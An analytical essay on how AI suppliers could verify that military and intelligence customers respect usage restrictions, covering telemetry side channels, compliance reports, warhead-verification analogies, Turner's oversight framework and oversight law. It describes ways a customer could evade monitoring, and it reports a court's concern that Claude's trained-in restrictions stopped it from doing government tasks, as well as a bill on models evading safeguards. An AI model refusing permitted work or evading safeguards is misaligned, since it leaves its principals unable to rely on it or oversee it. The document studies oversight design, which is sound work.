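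The researchers tried three defences: adding random padding to each packet, sending several tokens together, and inserting fake packets. On versions of GPT-4o mini, each reduced the classifier's score from about 98% to between 93% and 95%. Sending five or more tokens together worked much better on most other models they tested. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably removes the practical risk from current attacks.

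Usage telemetry could create a similar leak if it listed the time and length of every request. Such a list would be less detailed than a recording of every packet, but *Whisper Leak* describes earlier research in which the length of a model's answer could reveal the language it was translating into or the category it had assigned to an input. The supplier should therefore receive totals rather than a record of each request.

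The evidence of completeness has the same weakness. If a network tap sends the verifier one hash per request as the requests arrive, anyone who watches the cable can count the requests without understanding the hashes. The customer could hide the count by adding dummy hashes so that the total is the same every hour. But the verifier would need a way to check some of the dummies later, because otherwise the customer could pass off real requests as dummies.

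### What each remedy costs

The customer can also disclose less. Using coarser categories is often the way to do this that weakens verification least. If the restriction concerns domestic surveillance, the agency can merge its work on Yemen, Somalia and Sudan into "foreign intelligence", and the verifier loses very little. But it can't merge the translation of foreign calls with that of American ones, because the verifier has to check that distinction. Coarse categories also make mistakes harder to diagnose. A verifier who sees only "suspect" and "other" cannot tell whether a rise in suspect requests comes from new surveillance or from one team whose permitted work the classifier mislabels.

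Delaying a report protects secrets that expire. If the report on January comes out at the end of July, it cannot warn anyone about a raid in February, but it can still reveal a source the agency still uses or a lasting interest in a country. The delay also means that the verifier learns of violations later. If forbidden surveillance began on 1 January, it could continue for seven months before the first report on it appeared. By then the contract might have ended, or the people under surveillance might have suffered the harm that the restriction was meant to prevent.

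If an agency postpones its report whenever it is busy, the delay also reveals that something is happening, much as the contractor's missing runs did. Fixed dates prevent this, but only if the agency keeps to them even during a war. They also rule out an immediate public warning when the software finds something serious. If inspectors check the equipment only on those dates, the customer knows when it has to comply, so inspections need to remain unpredictable.

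With a threshold, the agency reports a number only when it is large enough. In the example of the region, the table would show "fewer than 20,000" both in a quiet week and before the operation. But the agency would also know how much forbidden use it could hide. If the threshold applied separately to each label, the agency could split 30,000 forbidden requests evenly between two labels, and neither count would be reported. Crossing a threshold also reveals more than an ordinary change in a noisy count, because the reader learns that the true number has passed a known value.

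The useful report that reveals the least is a single pass or fail result, but the parties would have to choose how many alarms count as a failure. The agency in the earlier example makes 10 million requests a month and has about 10,000 false alarms and a classifier that detects 90% of forbidden requests. If it fails only above 20,000 alarms, it could make about 11,000 forbidden requests a month and still pass. If the limit is 10,500, it could make only about 550, but an honest agency would fail whenever a small change in its permitted work added 1,000 false alarms.

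The verifier also can't tell from a pass whether the agency was close to the limit or whether the classifier is getting worse. The customer would still have to release the classifier's error rates separately.

A verifier that could choose a new yes-or-no question each time would learn much more. It could ask whether the agency had made more than 8,000 requests about a region, then ask about 4,000 or 12,000 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Fourteen answers would be enough to find any total up to 16,000. The parties therefore need to fix the question in advance, and the program should answer only that question.

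### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. If a country agrees to dismantle warheads, the other side wants to know that the containers hold real ones, but the owner cannot let inspectors see the design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, an automated device that measures the secret object, analyses the result internally and displays only a verdict, such as a green or red light.

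The 2012 conference paper *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, distinguishes two ways of reaching the verdict. An attribute system checks properties that the parties have agreed on, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. A template system compares the object's measurements with those of a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. One American system, TRIS, uses a template of only 16 numbers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020).

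The owner worries that the device will leak the measurements, and the inspector worries that the owner has rigged the light. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) say in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* that engineers have so far found it difficult to build a device that both sides can trust. A compliance program in a trusted execution environment is essentially an information barrier for conversations, and it raises the same two worries.

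*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to check a warhead without recording its secret design. A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at an array of detectors, which count the neutrons that get through. The pattern of counts would normally reveal the design, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring it up to an agreed total, say 1,000. The owner preloads 700 counts where 300 neutrons should get through, and 450 where 550 should.

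After the measurement, every detector reads about 1,000, as it would if nothing had blocked the neutrons. The inspectors can look at all the readings without learning the warhead's shape. If someone has removed plutonium, so that 400 neutrons get through at the first spot, that detector will read about 1,100.

The owner could try to cheat by preloading the detectors to match a fake warhead. The inspectors therefore also measure a reference warhead that they trust, perhaps one they picked from a deployed missile. The owner prepares two arrays of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which array to use on which object. If the owner has one fake and made one array to match it, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors pair the two. Ignoring measurement errors, the chance of this happening five times in a row is about 3%.

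Philippe and colleagues tested the method on aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a cover. Their detectors contained a material in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so they had no electronics for either side to tamper with. When the hidden cubes matched the reference, the readings were flat apart from random noise. The test clearly detected an added or missing steel cube, but it was less certain when the researchers swapped a steel cube for an aluminium one. They left tests with nuclear material for later.

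### Lawful use has no template

The warhead protocol depends on two warheads of the same type being almost identical. Lawful uses of a language model don't resemble each other in this way. One analyst translates a speech, another looks for errors in a parts list and a third writes code, so no reference conversation exists that all permitted conversations should match.

A verifier could instead compare this month's pattern of use with that of an earlier month that inspectors had approved. But this would detect any change in use, whether or not it involved wrongdoing. The agency would fail the check if its use changed as it prepared for a lawful operation, and it would pass if it had already been conducting surveillance during the approved month and the inspectors had missed it.

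Finding a trustworthy reference is difficult even for warheads. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a Sandia National Laboratories review of the method, that a perfect match shows only that the objects are alike. Unless inspectors have an independent reason to trust the reference, every object they test could be equivalent to an empty container.

The attribute system is a closer parallel, because the labels in a compliance report are also properties the parties choose in advance. But as Glaser, Barak and Goldston noted in 2012, once the parties set the thresholds, the owner knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected. An agency that knew the classifier's labels could likewise design its surveillance to avoid them.

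The verifier of an AI contract also has to determine whether any of millions of requests are forbidden and whether the customer has hidden some of them, whereas a nuclear inspector has to determine whether a particular object is a warhead and can keep watch over its container. Concealment is a problem in nuclear verification too, since a country might hide undeclared warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) proposes that countries track their warheads with cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs instead of intrusive inspections. This scheme looks more like the proposed compliance log than the neutron measurement does, because it concerns records.

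Software is easier to check repeatedly than a warhead, because a computer can rerun the classifier on the same log as often as the parties like. Marleau and colleagues estimate that one neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, so inspectors could probably not make many more than tens of measurements of each object.

### An alarm also discloses something

The neutron method protects the design only when the test succeeds. If the object does not match, the readings are no longer flat, and the differences reveal part of the secret preload. Philippe and colleagues suggest that this risk may deter an owner from cheating, but an honest owner could lose secrets too. According to Marleau and colleagues, a slightly misplaced object could reveal edges inside the warhead, and errors too small to notice in one test could add up over many. If the neutron source failed to fire, the detectors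 would show the entire preload.

The verifier would learn little about an agency's work from a passing compliance report, but a failing one would reveal that the agency probably did something specific. If the contract banned domestic surveillance, a fail could expose a classified programme that the agency's lawyers consider legal. If it banned using the model to select targets in one named country, a fail would reveal both the activity and the place. Reporting a single result for several restrictions would disclose less, but the verifier would find it harder to decide what to investigate.

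Even a false alarm can expose one of the agency's secrets. If analysts preparing a rescue abroad looked up the hostages' American relatives, the classifier might mistake this for domestic surveillance. The agency could truthfully deny breaking the rule, but someone would have to describe the rescue to prove it. The harm depends largely on who hears the explanation. An inspector inside the agency may already know about the operation, but the supplier's staff should not know about it.

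The response to an alarm can also reveal that it occurred. If inspectors visit an office only after an alarm, anyone who sees them arrive will know there was one. They could instead visit ten offices every month, starting with those that had alarms and choosing the rest at random. An office then could not tell from a visit alone whether it was under suspicion, and outsiders would see the same number of visits every month. The random visits would take inspectors' time but might also uncover forbidden uses that the classifier had missed.

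## Who may examine an alarm, and what can they do about it?

If an agency's monthly compliance table shows a sudden rise in flagged requests, an examiner has to find out whether the cause is a forbidden use or a classifier's mistake. The examiner will have to read some of the requests, and probably the court orders and database records behind them. All of this is classified, so the examiner must have a clearance and a need to know. If the examiner finds a violation, someone must also have the power to act on it.

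### A framework drafted for Google

Alex Turner, then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote what is probably the most detailed public plan for such cases. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says he drafted it in March 2026 as a counteroffer to the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms. He hoped Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, would champion it, but Dean did not take up his suggestion to lead the proposed review board. On 1 April Turner sent the 25-page draft to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they never gave him an assessment. Less than four weeks later, the press reported that Google had signed a contract with the Pentagon, and Turner left the company.

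Turner says the contract's ethical provisions are worded as "should not" and bind nobody. The OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, likewise describes a deal that covers any lawful government purpose and does not restrict autonomous weapons or surveillance. Turner has since published a generic version of his framework for any company that sells both cloud computing and AI, but no company appears to have adopted it.

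*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* contains two restrictions, which Turner calls standards. Standard 1 requires human control over each use of force, and Standard 2 forbids untargeted profiling. A customer's permitted uses of a model depend on how well the supplier can monitor it.

| Tier | Where the model runs | What the supplier can do during use | Permitted work |
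|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier's own cloud | Monitor, update the classifiers and suspend service | Any work that meets both standards |
| 2 | The customer's premises, with a permanent connection to the supplier | The same, with access for its cleared staff | Any work that meets both standards |
| 3 | An air-gapped network | Nothing | Only work that has no bearing on either standard |

Tier 2 would be awkward for classified work. A classified network normally has no outside connection, so the supplier would have to run its own end of the link as a classified facility.

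On tier 3, the customer gets a model built for one task, such as predicting when machines need repair. The supplier first tries to remove the model's other abilities, so that restoring them would cost more than they are worth. The licence runs for 12 months, and the supplier alone decides whether to renew it.

The framework lists translation and speech-to-text as suitable tier 3 tasks, which is a serious gap. The Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance. A model that cannot profile anyone could still turn millions of intercepted phone calls into searchable English, and another program could then build the profiles.

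### Telemetry, reviewers and suspension

For tiers 1 and 2, the framework requires "continuous usage telemetry" that can detect patterns of use related to the two standards. The review board would examine the detection system's design once a year. Turner leaves almost everything else about the telemetry open, including what the software records, whether it reads content, how many false alarms are acceptable and who looks at a flagged request first. He also doesn't say how a supplier would check that the telemetry is complete, though this is less of a problem on tier 1, where the supplier runs the servers.

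The board has seven members. At least four come from AI research, and two come from teams that work on government contracts, as a concession to the sales side of the company. Only two or three hold a Top Secret clearance with access to specially protected intelligence. The majority stays uncleared so that secrecy rules cannot constrain the whole board. The cleared members study the classified details of a deployment and write an unclassified summary for the others. If a majority of the board doubts a summary, it can appoint another cleared reviewer, possibly from outside the company, and compare the two versions. The agency would still have to agree that the second reviewer had a need to know.

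Under Turner's proposal, a customer that insists on "all lawful use" must show the cleared members and the company's general counsel the legal memoranda behind its intended uses. A neutral third-party auditor then verifies compliance. Turner does not specify who would qualify as the auditor, what the auditor could read or who would pay. Both sides have to agree on the auditor, so a reluctant customer could reject every candidate.

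The board cannot block a contract. The chief scientist or the chief executive can override its findings, but must explain why in writing within 30 days. The company's AI employees learn from an annual report how often findings were overridden. The board has a firm veto only over removing or weakening the monitoring.

Turner describes the chief scientist as the design's "single root of trust", because that person appoints the board. Dean left Google in August. Under the framework, his powers would have passed to the board's chair, so in principle the board could have survived his departure.

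The rules on suspension are stricter about obstruction than about violations. If a customer restricts the supplier's monitoring, staff access or audits, the supplier must suspend service within 15 days unless the customer restores enough access. If the supplier has reason to suspect a violation, it must be able to suspend service within 72 hours, but it doesn't have to do so. A footnote leaves the decision to the chief scientist and the chief executive, who may restrict particular functions instead if a full suspension would endanger people. If a violation is confirmed, the supplier may end the contract but is not required to.

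There is some sense in this, because an automatic cut-off during a battle could kill soldiers, and a customer that blocks monitoring can usually fix the problem by unblocking it. But by the earlier estimate, one processor could profile 40,000 people in about 12 days, so an agency on tier 2 could shut the supplier out, finish the job and restore access before the 15-day deadline. To prevent this, the contract would have to require the agency to hand over the missing telemetry as well as restore access.

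### Can the government classify a finding?

Turner's framework depends on cleared members being able to tell their colleagues what they concluded. Turner accepts that the government may classify its own programmes, sources and methods, but argues that a cleared member's compliance finding is an employee's professional judgement about the company's product and is therefore "not subject to government classification authority".

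The executive order that governs classification gives this claim some support. It allows officials to classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. An employee's opinion that a deployment breaks company policy does not obviously meet any of these conditions.

But the order protects classified facts wherever they appear. Anyone who restates or paraphrases such a fact in a new document, including a company employee, has to carry over its classification. Suppose a cleared member learns that an agency is using the model to profile the users of a foreign messaging app, and writes only "This deployment does not comply with Standard 2". A colleague who knows which agency the customer is can then infer that it profiles people in bulk, so the sentence discloses classified information if that fact is classified.

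The framework would share this information quite widely. Any employee assigned to a deployment could ask for its compliance status, and if the leadership had overridden a finding, the answer would include the standard involved. The claim is therefore strongest for a verdict that covers many contracts and gives no reasons, and weakest for a verdict about one secret programme, especially if it gives reasons.

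The government may not need to win this argument, because cleared members sign nondisclosure agreements and need their clearances to do the job. An agency that objects to a summary can try to have a member's clearance suspended, and judges have rarely second-guessed such decisions on their merits since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The framework offers the member an outside lawyer and suspends the duty to report only if that lawyer confirms a credible legal risk. But the lawyer might have to see the classified facts to assess that risk, and the agency decides who sees them.

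It would be safer to settle what reviewers may report before signing the contract. The supplier has most of its bargaining power then, because the customer does not yet have the model. Agencies write classification guides, which specify which facts about a programme are secret and at what level. The supplier could ask for a guide that lets its reviewers report "compliant", "not compliant" or "unable to determine" without further permission. Turner's related safeguard is for the company to refuse any contract under which classification would prevent the monitoring.

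### The "operational veto"

The Pentagon's more basic objection to supplier control is that it would give the supplier a veto over operations. In the memorandum behind Anthropic's designation, Michael wrote that the company "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by putting restrictive terms in its contracts. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Sharon Swingle, a government lawyer, repeated the charge before the D.C. Circuit in May and added that the software might contain red lines "that the government isn't aware of".

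Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The democratic case for this view is that the people who decide how a country fights should answer to its voters, and a supplier's executives do not. This is a good argument against letting a supplier approve missions, but a weaker one against a restriction the government freely signed, since accountable officials agreed to it.

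Anthropic replied that it could not and would not exercise a veto, and that it had offered contract language expressly disclaiming one. It also said that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of arguing about them in public.

The D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned about whether Claude would work. It noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing government tasks, and that a dispute during an overseas operation had left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". Telemetry does not cause such refusals, and it could reduce the uncertainty, for example by showing how often the model refuses requests and for what type of work.

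However, a supplier that adopted Turner's framework could not use Anthropic's defence that it saw nothing and could stop nothing, because the supplier would have continuous telemetry and a switch. But the Pentagon has accepted something similar in OpenAI's safety stack, so it seems to mind a supplier's technical power less than the supplier's claim to decide which missions are acceptable.

The 2018 supply-chain statute creates a further problem because its definition of a supply-chain risk, read literally, comes close to describing usage telemetry and suspension. It covers the risk that any person may, among other things, "extract data" or otherwise manipulate a system so as to "surveil" or "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that the definition covers only hostile, covert acts, because Congress had been thinking of companies such as Kaspersky, a Russian software maker, and Huawei, a Chinese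 maker of telecoms equipment. On that reading, telemetry that the Pentagon had agreed to could hardly be a supply-chain risk.

The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge and paid little attention to motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, so its alarm is unsurprising, but the concern is reasonable. The case was about a model that might not perform, and no court appears to have decided whether telemetry that the parties have agreed to counts as extracting data.

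A supplier can reduce this legal risk by never collecting the data itself. If the customer's computer produces the compliance table and the customer's own officer releases it, the supplier has extracted nothing. However, the supplier must then rely on attestations and independent records to know that the table is accurate.

The supplier can also penalise a violation without interrupting any operation. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it, so the supplier could leave it running and withhold the next version. The customer's model would then fall behind over the following months. Turner's 12-month licences work in a similar way, though he does not say whether an expired licence would disable the software or merely make its use a breach of contract. If it disabled the software, it would act as a kill switch, but the customer would know the date in advance.

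### Five possible examiners

The supplier does not have to be the one who investigates an alarm. The table compares it with four alternatives.

| Examiner | Access to classified facts | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cleared staff | Whatever the agency grants, which it can withdraw | Their employer earns money from the contract | Suspend service if the supplier runs it; otherwise decline to renew |
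| Neutral auditor | Whatever the contract and the agency allow | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Report a result to which the contract attaches consequences |
| Inspector general | Broad access to the agency's records by law | Works inside the department; the president can dismiss the holder | Investigate, demand documents and report to Congress |
| Congressional committee | Classified briefings and documents, sometimes after a struggle | Separate from the agency, but partisan | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, cut funds and change the law |
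| Court | Evidence that the parties provide or the judge orders | High | Award damages or order a halt, if someone can bring a case |

The supplier's staff understand the model best, and their company can act quickly if it runs the servers, as Microsoft did when it disabled services for an Israeli unit. But they see only what the customer lets them see, and their company may lose hundreds of millions of dollars if they report a violation.

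A cleared engineer who notices a forbidden use has one lawful way to report it. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to Congress's intelligence committees. The act covers serious abuses and violations of law but excludes disagreements about policy. An engineer could therefore use it to report an unlawful search, but perhaps not a lawful one that the supplier had forbidden.

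A neutral auditor could judge the contract as written, without a supplier's commercial interest or an agency's wish to protect itself. Finding one may be difficult, because most people with the right clearances have worked for the government or its contractors and may hope to do so again. The parties could appoint the auditor for several years and pay in advance, so that neither could dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome result.

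An inspector general, the official who investigates waste and misconduct inside a department, has the easiest access. The Pentagon's inspector general already has cleared staff who can compare a model's log with legal orders and personnel records, and none of this material would have to leave the government. If the contract restricts how the model is used, the inspector general can treat a breach as a contracting problem even when the use was lawful.

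Review by the inspector general works well if one analyst or a small programme is hiding something from the department, but less well if the Secretary of Defense approves of the forbidden use. The Inspector General Act lets the Secretary stop an audit that touches intelligence or operational plans if he considers this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days. President Trump also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, so inspectors general know they can lose their jobs.

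Congress can act even when the Secretary objects. A committee that learned of a blocked audit could summon officials to a closed hearing or withhold money from the programme. Congress could also put the restriction into law, which would bind the agency whichever model it used. But the committees cannot search millions of requests themselves, and they rely heavily on agencies to tell them what exists. With a compliance report, they would at least have a better idea of where to direct their questions.

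Courts have the strongest powers but the fewest opportunities to use them. People under secret surveillance rarely know about it, so they can seldom show a judge that it has harmed them. A supplier could sue over a broken contract, but secrecy may prevent the judge from deciding who is right. After the Navy cancelled a contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft, the manufacturers argued that the Navy had withheld secret knowledge they needed to build the plane. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011) that because state secrets kept judges from examining this defence, courts should leave both sides as they were before the lawsuit.

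Judges also differ in how closely they will examine military matters. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that the court warned against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the government's file on the same dispute and called it "slim".

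Victims may find it easier to sue the supplier than the government. Turner's framework cites *Al Shimari v. CACI*, in which a federal appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against a contractor for conspiring to torture prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The government was immune. No court has yet held an AI supplier liable on a similar theory, but Turner uses the case to argue that a supplier should document its checks. He would also have a company lawyer attend every board meeting so that the findings become privileged. This would make the board more attractive to executives but much less useful to a court, because a plaintiff could not demand the findings, while the company could still choose to release them in its own defence.

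These examiners could divide the work. A contract might require that the monthly table go to the supplier and any alarm go to the inspector general, who would investigate and tell the supplier "violation", "no violation" or "unable to examine". The supplier would learn nothing about the operation itself. If the Secretary blocked the investigation, the supplier would be told "unable to examine" and Congress would receive a notice. The Pentagon would have to agree to this arrangement, or Congress would have to impose it.

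### Laws and contract clauses

As of 2026, no federal law or standard procurement clause appears to give suppliers a right to monitor how the military uses their models. The Pentagon's contracting policy works against such a right. According to Turner, Hegseth's January order gave AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept "any lawful use". In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

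The closest thing to a monitoring duty applies to the agencies. The defence policy act for the 2026 fiscal year is already law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes. Section 6602 requires the heads of intelligence agencies to "track and evaluate" the AI they buy or build, including its lawfulness. Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions* calls these rules "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance. An agency could hardly evaluate lawfulness without some record of use, which an inspector general or a committee could ask to see but a supplier could not.

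Several proposals from 2026 would add to the Pentagon's own records or policies. In June, Representative Janelle Bynum proposed an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) that covers audit trails for the department's AI systems, showing who changed a component, when and why, along with each system's use cases. This would help an inspector find out whether someone had switched off a classifier, but an audit trail of software changes does not record requests. The same month, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill, *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

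The House Armed Services Committee drafted sections for the 2027 defence bill on deploying AI models rapidly and updating the policy for autonomous systems. The 8 December version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a pilot programme for software that automatically checks the data security of AI systems. Such tools typically locate sensitive data and identify who can access it, which could help reveal an unregistered copy of a log or database.

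The most specific proposal would have suppliers report to the Pentagon. Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October. According to Vincent, it would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to disclose who has access to their models' weights, report a theft of weights within 72 hours, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. Banks said the bill would give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs", but it would not help suppliers see whether their red lines are being respected.

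The bill could nevertheless give the Pentagon a reason to accept some telemetry. Suppliers would also have to report worrying behaviour by a model, such as evading its safeguards or acting without a prompt, within seven days of finding it material. A company in Anthropic's former position could not detect such behaviour on a classified network. To get these warnings about the models it uses, the Pentagon would have to let the supplier receive some information about what they do, or have its own staff watch for the behaviour and tell the supplier.
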